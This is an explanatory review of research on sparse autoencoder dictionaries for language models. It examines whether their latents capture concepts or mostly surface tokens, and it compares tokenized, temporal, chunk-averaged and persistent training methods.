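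In an invented example with a = b = 3, λ = 1 and 100 directions for g, the two parts are about equally long. As in the earlier loss formula, the penalty lowers each latent's strength by λ/2, or 0.5, and turns off any latent that would have been weaker than that. The cue latent still fires at 2.5, but the variation has a typical strength of only 0.3 along each of its 100 directions, so most of its latents turn off. Those that stay on together keep only about 3% of the variation's squared length.

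Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. With a fixed k, TopK can keep only a small part of variation that is spread over very many directions. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of training.

The argument does not require v₁ to represent a word, though. If the language model had a single direction for "this text is reasoning", the dictionary could keep it with no greater sparsity penalty. The theory shows that sparsity favours whatever many texts share along one direction. That could be a concept or a cue word, depending on the language model, so the insertion and rewording tests are needed to tell which.

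These tests show where latents fire but not whether the model uses them. In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified three candidate latents one at a time while the larger Gemma 3 model answered multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The last two figures are below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so the intervention probably damaged the model's output in general. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the latents contribute to reasoning.

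### One word with several meanings

Ambiguous words allow a simpler test, because the token stays the same while its meaning changes. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs, as with "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth", and different meanings in the other half, as with outer space and the space between his teeth.

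For each pair, they checked whether the same latent fired most strongly on the word both times. If latents track meaning, this should happen when the meanings match and not when they differ. The table gives the results for three public dictionaries, including one of Bloom's for GPT-2 small.

| Language model | Same strongest latent, same meaning | Same strongest latent, different meanings | Accuracy |
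|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 |

Chance accuracy is 0.5. A dictionary whose strongest latent depended only on the token would have 100% in both columns and would also score 0.5. In the Pythia and Gemma dictionaries, a change of meaning had almost no effect on which latent was strongest. The GPT-2 dictionary did better, but the same latent was still usually strongest for both meanings.

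The test uses only the strongest latent, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose a latent for the word "space" fires at strength 8 in both sentences, an astronomy latent fires at 5 in the first, and a latent for gaps fires at 5 in the second. The dictionary would separate the two meanings, but the pair would fail the test. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the token often dominates, but weaker evidence that the dictionary lacks the meaning.

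Some pairs do have different strongest latents for the two meanings. In one of the team's own dictionaries, the strongest latent for "space" in the sentence about astronauts promotes words such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the strongest latent in the sentence about teeth promotes "occupied" and "vacated". These dictionaries reached an accuracy of about 0.67, but the team had trained them on text from the same collection as the test sentences. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, different meanings had different strongest latents more often from about layer 6 onward, which fits the general shift from surface form to meaning in later layers.

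Another example from Minegishi and colleagues, "ball" in the sense of a dance, is less clear. The strongest latent most strongly promotes the output token "oons", which completes "balloons". They take "park", further down the list of promoted tokens, as a sign of the social event, but the list looks at least as much like a set of endings for words that begin with "ball".

### How the choice of examples can mislead

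Most people have seen only a few of a dictionary's latents and a few passages for each. The choice of latents and the choice of passages can each make the dictionary look more conceptual than it is.

Suppose a latent fires on every comma, with strengths that follow a bell curve around an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In contracts the average is 6. In a sample of a million commas, only 1% come from contracts. Yet about 19 of the 20 strongest examples will come from contracts, because a strength of about 7.4, roughly what is needed to reach the top 20, is much rarer among other commas. Anyone who saw only those 20 passages could reasonably label the latent "contracts".

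Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid this by dividing each latent's activations into 11 ranges, from weak to strong, and having the rater score examples from different ranges separately. The explanations fitted examples from the stronger ranges better. Cunningham and colleagues likewise got much lower scores when they tested labels only on random fragments. Part of that drop comes from sampling, because a few hundred random tokens will rarely include any on which a rare latent fires strongly.

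The choice of latents has an even larger effect. In the census of the Qwen dictionary, 17.2% of the sampled latents passed as semantic. If that share holds for the whole dictionary, it contains about 11,000 semantic latents, so a paper could fill its figures with impressive examples even though most of the dictionary is not semantic. A random sample of ten latents would contain fewer than two semantic ones on average.

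The choice of which latents to display sometimes favours surface form over concepts. Bricken and colleagues call their detailed case studies "cherry-picked" for ease of analysis. The case studies include latents for Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences, because a simple program can recognise such text by its characters. Characters are surface form, even though the labels sound like topics. One could test whether the Arabic latent follows the language by trying Arabic written in Latin letters. Cunningham and colleagues displayed latents by counting the tokens that activate them. This works only for latents that fire on a few different tokens, so their examples were apostrophes, full stops, "the" and newlines.

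Even a random sample may leave some latents out. Before measuring how interpretable a typical latent was, Bricken and colleagues excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents in their main dictionary because they never or hardly ever fired. This is sensible for a study of working latents, but the resulting scores describe only the remaining 89%.

### In defence of low-level features

Low-level latents don't contradict the early papers, which did not claim that every latent is a concept. Bricken and colleagues use "monosemantic" for a latent that responds to one kind of thing, and a latent for commas fits that description as well as one for London boroughs. They also reported the many latents for "the". Cunningham and colleagues went a little further by calling their dictionaries a "semantically meaningful decomposition", which is hard to justify with scores that can be high for a latent for the letter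 "W".

A language model also has to predict surface form, such as commas, closing brackets and verb endings, so an account of the model that contained only concepts would leave out much of what it does. In one case study, Cunningham and colleagues examined a latent in the last layer that promotes closing brackets. A purely semantic dictionary would omit this latent, which they traced back to earlier latents for things that often appear in brackets, such as dates and acronyms.

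The results for Claude 3 Sonnet and the word "space" show that semantic latents also exist. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning may be spread across many latents, or that a single latent may combine a cue word with some aspect of reasoning. They still consider latents useful for finding patterns and steering models, but they object to treating a difference between two collections of text as proof of what a latent represents.

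The defence explains why a good dictionary should contain low-level latents, but not how many it should contain. The hundred or more latents for "the" could reflect distinctions the model makes, or only the way the autoencoder trains.

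## Can a different training method find more semantic features?

Dictionaries may contain so many low-level latents because language models represent little beyond surface patterns, or because the models represent much more and the dictionaries miss it. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) find the second explanation more plausible. To illustrate the problem, they searched the labels of one public dictionary and listed almost 60 latents for the word "the".

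New training methods can test the second explanation. If a different method finds latents for topics in the same model's activations, the model must have represented those topics. Ordinary dictionaries could still be right, though, because a token's activation may have a long component for the token and a short one for the topic. A method that finds more topics may just give more weight to the short component.

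### Storing a vector for each token

The most direct remedy is to rebuild the token without using any latents. Dooms and Wilhelm blame token latents on the uneven frequencies of tokens in the training text, and their Tokenized SAE adds one term to the decoder:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

Here t is the token the model has just read, and W_lookup is a table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. When t is a comma, the decoder adds the comma's vector whether or not any latent is active. Suppose the comma's component has length 5 and the table supplies 4.5 of it. Without a sparsity penalty, a comma latent would then reduce the squared error on each comma by only 0.5² = 0.25, compared with 5² = 25 if there were no table.

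At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Tokenized SAEs trained 6 to 10 times faster than ordinary SAEs and reconstructed activations equally well with about 25% fewer active latents. Looking up a vector is quick, so the table adds only 3% to 5% to the training time for a given amount of text. But the table takes a lot of memory. For Gemma-2-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,304 numbers per activation, a full table would hold about 590 million numbers, almost eight times as many as a dictionary with 16,384 latents. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest storing vectors only for the most common tokens.

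Fewer than 5% of the latents in these dictionaries fire on any isolated token, compared with 76% in Bloom's dictionary for the same layer. The low rate is close to guaranteed, because the test uses the same activations that the table was built to reconstruct. Each vector in the table starts as a scaled copy of the activation that its token produces in isolation.

The blind ratings of complexity, in which 5 is the highest score, are more informative.

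| Type of autoencoder | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Each figure is based on only 20 latents, and Bloom's ordinary dictionary scored 2.5, so the advantage over a good ordinary dictionary may be much smaller than it appears in the table.

A list of the first 25 latents in the TopK version shows what replaced the single-token latents. Grouped by their descriptions, they look like this:

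| What the latent responds to | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A short sequence of tokens, sometimes with punctuation nearby | 10 | "shown that"; "in the" and one more token; a number and "feet" |
| Part of a word | 4 | a single letter in a Polish word |
| A short sequence with a common theme | 2 | defence |
| Repetition or a pattern in the preceding tokens | 2 | a token that has already occurred in the text |
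| An overall theme | 1 | film plots |
| Weak or unclear | 6 | |

Only one of the 25 clearly follows a topic. The table removed the need for single-token latents, but latents for n-grams and word fragments took up much of the space. Other latents in the same dictionary respond to a comma inside brackets and to the colon in a time of day. As a next step, Dooms and Wilhelm propose storing vectors for common n-grams as well.

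The table also helped in Pythia-1.4B, though less in later layers. At layer 12, replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6% with an ordinary dictionary and by 4.5% with a tokenized one. At layer 20, the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. These dictionaries were undertrained, because they were trained on only 70 million tokens.

### Rewarding latents that persist

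Bhalla and colleagues keep information about the token in the dictionary but try to separate it from information about the topic. Their Temporal SAE relies on the idea that a topic usually lasts for many tokens, while grammar and wording change from one token to the next.

The method assigns 20% of the latents to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. The loss has two reconstruction terms, one for the high-level group alone and one for all the latents together. This nested arrangement comes from the Matryoshka SAE, an earlier design in which small dictionaries sit inside larger ones. The method adds a contrastive loss to this design, which rewards similarity between some pairs and difference between others.

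Write zᵢ for the strengths of the high-level latents on token i of a training batch, and z′ᵢ for their strengths on the token just before it in the same text. With s for cosine similarity, the loss for token i is

−log [ exp(s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)) ]

The sum covers the preceding tokens of every example in the batch, most of which come from other texts. (The full version adds a matching term with the two roles exchanged.) Suppose a batch contains one token from a recipe and one from a contract. These are the losses for three invented kinds of high-level group:

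| What the high-level latents follow | Similarity to the token before | Similarity to the other text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Nothing, because they never change | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Only the current token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

The second row shows why the loss needs the other texts. If the loss rewarded only similarity between neighbours, latents that never changed would be ideal.

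The formula has no term for meaning, though. British spelling, capital letters and table layout all persist from token to token, so latents for them would lower the loss too.

To see what the latents had learned, Bhalla and colleagues ran MMLU exam questions through Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and trained simple classifiers on the latents. The classifiers had to identify the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on subjects and questions, and about as well on parts of speech.

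The result for particular questions is the least surprising, because the loss directly rewards similar latents within a passage. Identifying the subject is a fairer test. The loss never treats two passages on the same subject as a match, and if they appear in the same batch it even pushes them apart. (This assumes that the classifiers were tested on new questions. Otherwise, recognising the question would be enough to know its subject.)

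Variations in training also show that the two abilities differ. The table gives the change in accuracy for Pythia-160M when the classifiers use five latents.

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise differences between neighbours, without comparing other texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Match each token with a random recent one instead of its neighbour | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
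| Put half of the latents in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |

The first row suggests that the comparison with other texts helps identify the subject as well as the question. In the second row, similarity over longer distances makes the question much easier to identify but doesn't help with the subject. Latents can therefore become more consistent within a passage without becoming more semantic.

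The high-level group also contains about as much information on part of speech as the low-level group. This is because the first reconstruction term requires the high-level latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, which they can't do well without encoding information about the token.

On Gemma-2-2B, Temporal SAEs reconstruct activations almost as well as BatchTopK SAEs, explaining 75% of the variance compared with 76%. Automated label scores are 0.83 for all three designs, but these scores do not measure how semantic a latent is. Training requires the preceding token's activation for every token in a batch, so batches must be smaller to fit in the same amount of memory. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the same loss to video, describes a direct trade-off between the strength of the contrastive term and reconstruction.

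High-level latents also seem useful for steering, which means increasing a latent's strength while the model writes. When Bhalla and colleagues strongly amplified a Temporal SAE latent for medical case reports, the model still wrote about a patient. With the corresponding Matryoshka latent at the same setting, it wrote a long string of repeated digits. Across 30 features, steering with the Temporal SAE gave the best combinations of relevance and coherence. However, steering applies a latent to every token, which suits latents trained to stay active.

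### Averaging over a passage

In *Beyond Token Scale*, the September 2026 paper with the census, Wang and colleagues change what the autoencoder receives. They divide text into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and average the activations in each chunk:

μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_L) / L

Their Mean-Chunk SAE then reconstructs μ with the usual loss. Suppose a comma adds a component of length 5 to one token in 25, while the topic adds a component of length 2 to every token. On a comma token, the squared lengths are 25 and 4, so missing the comma's component would add more to the loss. Averaging shrinks the comma's component to 5/25 = 0.2, so its squared length falls to 0.04, while the topic's squared length stays at 4. Most passages also have a similar share of commas, so the decoder's constant can supply much of what remains of the comma's component.

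Averaging doesn't remove surface form entirely, because a passage full of semicolons or first-person pronouns will still have an unusual average. The Cross-Chunk SAE therefore encodes one chunk and predicts the average of the *neighbouring* chunk from the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the first contains no direct trace of the second. Details that occur in only one chunk do little to help the prediction. A shared subject helps a lot, but so does a shared style or format, so this target doesn't single out meaning either.

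A third version, Joint-Chunk, reconstructs the chunk with all of its latents and predicts the neighbour with half of them.

### How much more semantic are the chunk latents?

In the census, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents passed as semantic, compared with 17.2% for the ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The two dictionaries used the same language model, training text and number of latents, so the difference comes from the training method or the test.

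The test may favour chunk latents somewhat, because the judge model apparently wasn't shown where in a passage a latent fired. This doesn't matter for a chunk latent, which responds to the whole passage, but it can hide what a token latent responds to. A latent for expressions of doubt might fire on two words of a passage about farming, and the judge could easily miss the connection. But it would take many such cases to explain a doubling. Almost two thirds of the Mean-Chunk latents still failed the test, so averaging did not produce a mainly semantic dictionary.

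Wang and colleagues also tested whether the latents could match passages from the same document. For each query, they mixed the correct passage, which shared few words with the query, with 748 passages from other documents. The correct passage ranked in the top five for 77.0% of queries with Cross-Chunk and 64.1% with the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level methods. Chance alone would put it there about 0.7% of the time.

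This is a useful result for anyone who wants to search documents, but Cross-Chunk had a large advantage, because predicting a neighbouring passage from the same document is what it was trained to do. A test on scientific papers from eight fields is further from its training. For each paper, the researchers looked at ten of the papers with the most similar latents and counted how many were from the same field:

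| Autoencoder | Neighbours from the same field |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 66.7% |
| Temporal | 67.8% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% |

Mean-Chunk grouped texts by subject no better than the ordinary dictionary did, despite having twice the share of semantic latents. A dictionary can therefore contain more latents that a judge recognises as concepts without being better at this task. The small gain from Cross-Chunk suggests that predicting the neighbour helps with subjects more than averaging does.

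### Backtracking without the word "wait"

The methods differed most in a test of reasoning. For each method, Wang and colleagues chose one latent for backtracking (abandoning one plan for another) and tested it on 100 new passages that describe backtracking without the usual cue words. The Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the passages, while the latents from the two token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5%.

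The researchers had set each latent's threshold so that no more than 5% of unrelated documents would trigger it. The token latents' detection rate on the reworded passages was therefore no better than their false alarm rate. This fits the earlier finding that many supposed reasoning latents respond to vocabulary.

However, the passages were harder for the token-level dictionaries by design. Wang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the language model that wrote them, to remove the standard cue words and the words that activated the BatchTopK and Temporal latents. They did not identify or remove the words that contributed most to the Mean-Chunk latent. They argue that a search for reasoning should also find passages without familiar cues. That is a good reason to use such passages, but a fair comparison would also remove the words that contribute most to each chunk latent.

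A second set of passages kept the token latents' trigger words and removed the reasoning. The researchers scored both sets together by averaging two rates: how often a latent fires on reasoning without trigger words, and how often it doesn't fire on trigger words without reasoning. A latent that always fired or never fired would score 50%, because it would pass one test and fail the other. Across five kinds of reasoning, BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, above 50% but far from reliable.

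The Temporal result is surprising because this method should favour meaning over wording. Its latents had the best detection rate on the original passages, so they were good at finding reasoning expressed in its usual vocabulary. But a score of 25.9% means that they mostly fired on the cue words without the reasoning, and not on the reasoning without the cue words. Smoother latents are evidently not always less dependent on particular words.

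### What averaging discards

The methods differ in how much of the activation they leave out.

| Method | What the latents no longer have to reconstruct | Smallest unit that a researcher can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenized | The typical vector for the current token | One token |
| Temporal | Nothing, though the token detail should move to the low-level group | One token |
| Mean-Chunk | Differences between the tokens of a passage | One passage |
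| Cross-Chunk | Those differences, and anything the neighbouring passage doesn't help to predict | One passage |

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, measured the loss of token detail. They trained autoencoders on activations from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over whole conversation turns. The table gives the reconstruction error as a share of the activation's squared length. Lower is better, and a decoder that always returned zeros would score 1.

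| Autoencoder | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged dictionary is unsuitable for studying single tokens. For example, it can't show how a model handles "The key that the guards carry", where the next verb has to agree with "key". The average mixes the activations for every word, so a researcher can't trace information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. The average also includes tokens that come after the verb, which the model had not yet processed when it made the prediction.

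Averaging can also weaken semantic information. Some models store the content of a sentence at its full stop. If a passage of 128 tokens has five full stops, averaging shrinks a component that appears only at those full stops to about 4% of its original length. Der and colleagues suggest studying this uneven spread of information in later research.

In return, averaging gives a short description of a long text. In one example from their study, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged dictionary's active latents included ones for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, while the ordinary dictionary's main latents were about digits and calculation. For an outline of a blog post on car safety, the ordinary dictionary had a latent for the word "design" and its variants, while the turn-averaged dictionary had latents for car repair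 and safety regulations. The researchers chose these examples because the contrast was clear, so they show that such a contrast is possible but not how common it is.

The nested version in the table is meant to keep both kinds of information. Half of its latents are trained to reconstruct the turn's average, and the full set is trained to reconstruct each token. Its errors are close to the best in both columns. In the examples, though, it recovered only some of the high-level latents that the turn-averaged dictionary had found, and for the car-safety outline it had none for cars or regulations.

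### Letting the dictionary learn how long a latent lasts

Temporal and chunk-level SAEs assume which information should persist. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) first tested whether the latents of an ordinary SAE already persist. After a latent fired, they measured how far the activations of later tokens still extended along its direction. The signal faded gradually, and more slowly in real documents than in text assembled from unrelated sentences. An ordinary SAE doesn't represent this persistence because it encodes each token separately.

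This is some of the best evidence that the training method misses information that the model has. *Priors in Time* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at whole activations. These depend strongly on recent context, but SAEs treat tokens as if they were independent.

In a Persistent SAE, each latent has a state h that carries over from one token to the next:

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

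Here a(t) is the latent's new activation on token t, and the decoder uses h instead of a. Each latent learns its own λ, which is unrelated to the sparsity penalty. With λ = 0 the latent has no memory. With λ = 0.9 its state falls by half in about seven tokens, and with λ = 0.99 in about 69. Training optimizes only for reconstructing the model's activations with few new latent activations per token, so a latent becomes slow only if that helps with reconstruction.

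Most latents were fast, and a few were slow. Fast latents often responded to letters, parts of words or grammatical patterns, while slow ones more often responded to broad subjects. When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the subject of exam questions, the slowest latents worked nearly as well as latents chosen using the subject labels. Part of this advantage comes from the state, which combines evidence from many tokens.

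Slow latents received new activations unusually often on punctuation and conjunctions, while fast ones did so on nouns. A researcher who looked only at where a slow latent fires might label it "punctuation", even though its state helps to identify the subject. Slow latents also scored lower on automated interpretation, at 0.79 compared with 0.89 for fast ones on Gemma-2-2B. Keeping only the latents with the best labels would therefore discard many that carry information about the subject.

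### Tests by other researchers

The researchers who proposed each method also ran the main tests of it. Outside tests exist for Temporal SAEs, and the results are mixed.

Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs on the same two models Bhalla's team used. Reconstruction was again close to that of ordinary dictionaries. The table compares how much the latents change from token to token (lower numbers mean smoother latents).

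| Model | Group | Original study | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | High-level | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Low-level | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-160M | High-level | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | Low-level | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The Gemma result replicated exactly, but on Pythia the high-level group was less smooth than the low-level one. Luo and colleagues don't explain the reversal, which could come from a difference in training. In their plot of exam questions, the high-level latents separated the subjects only to a limited extent, whereas the original study had found clear clusters. They were comparing Temporal SAEs with their own method, so they aren't neutral judges either.

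The census by Wang and colleagues is a second outside test. On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, 16.8% of the Temporal SAE's latents passed as semantic, about the same as the 17.2% for BatchTopK. The contrastive loss apparently did not increase the share of semantic latents in the whole dictionary, but it may still have concentrated them in the high-level group. For example, if 40% of the high-level latents and 11% of the others were semantic, the total would still be 16.8%. Checking this would require separate counts for the two groups.

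Tokenized SAEs don't seem to have had a comparable outside test. For averaging, the nearest thing to a replication is Der and colleagues' work on conversation turns, which used a different model and different text and was published three months before the chunk-level study. A judge model rated their turn-averaged latents as describing the general character of a turn more completely than ordinary latents did. This supports using averages to describe whole passages, but the result concerns only the latents active on a given text, so it doesn't show what share of the dictionary is semantic.
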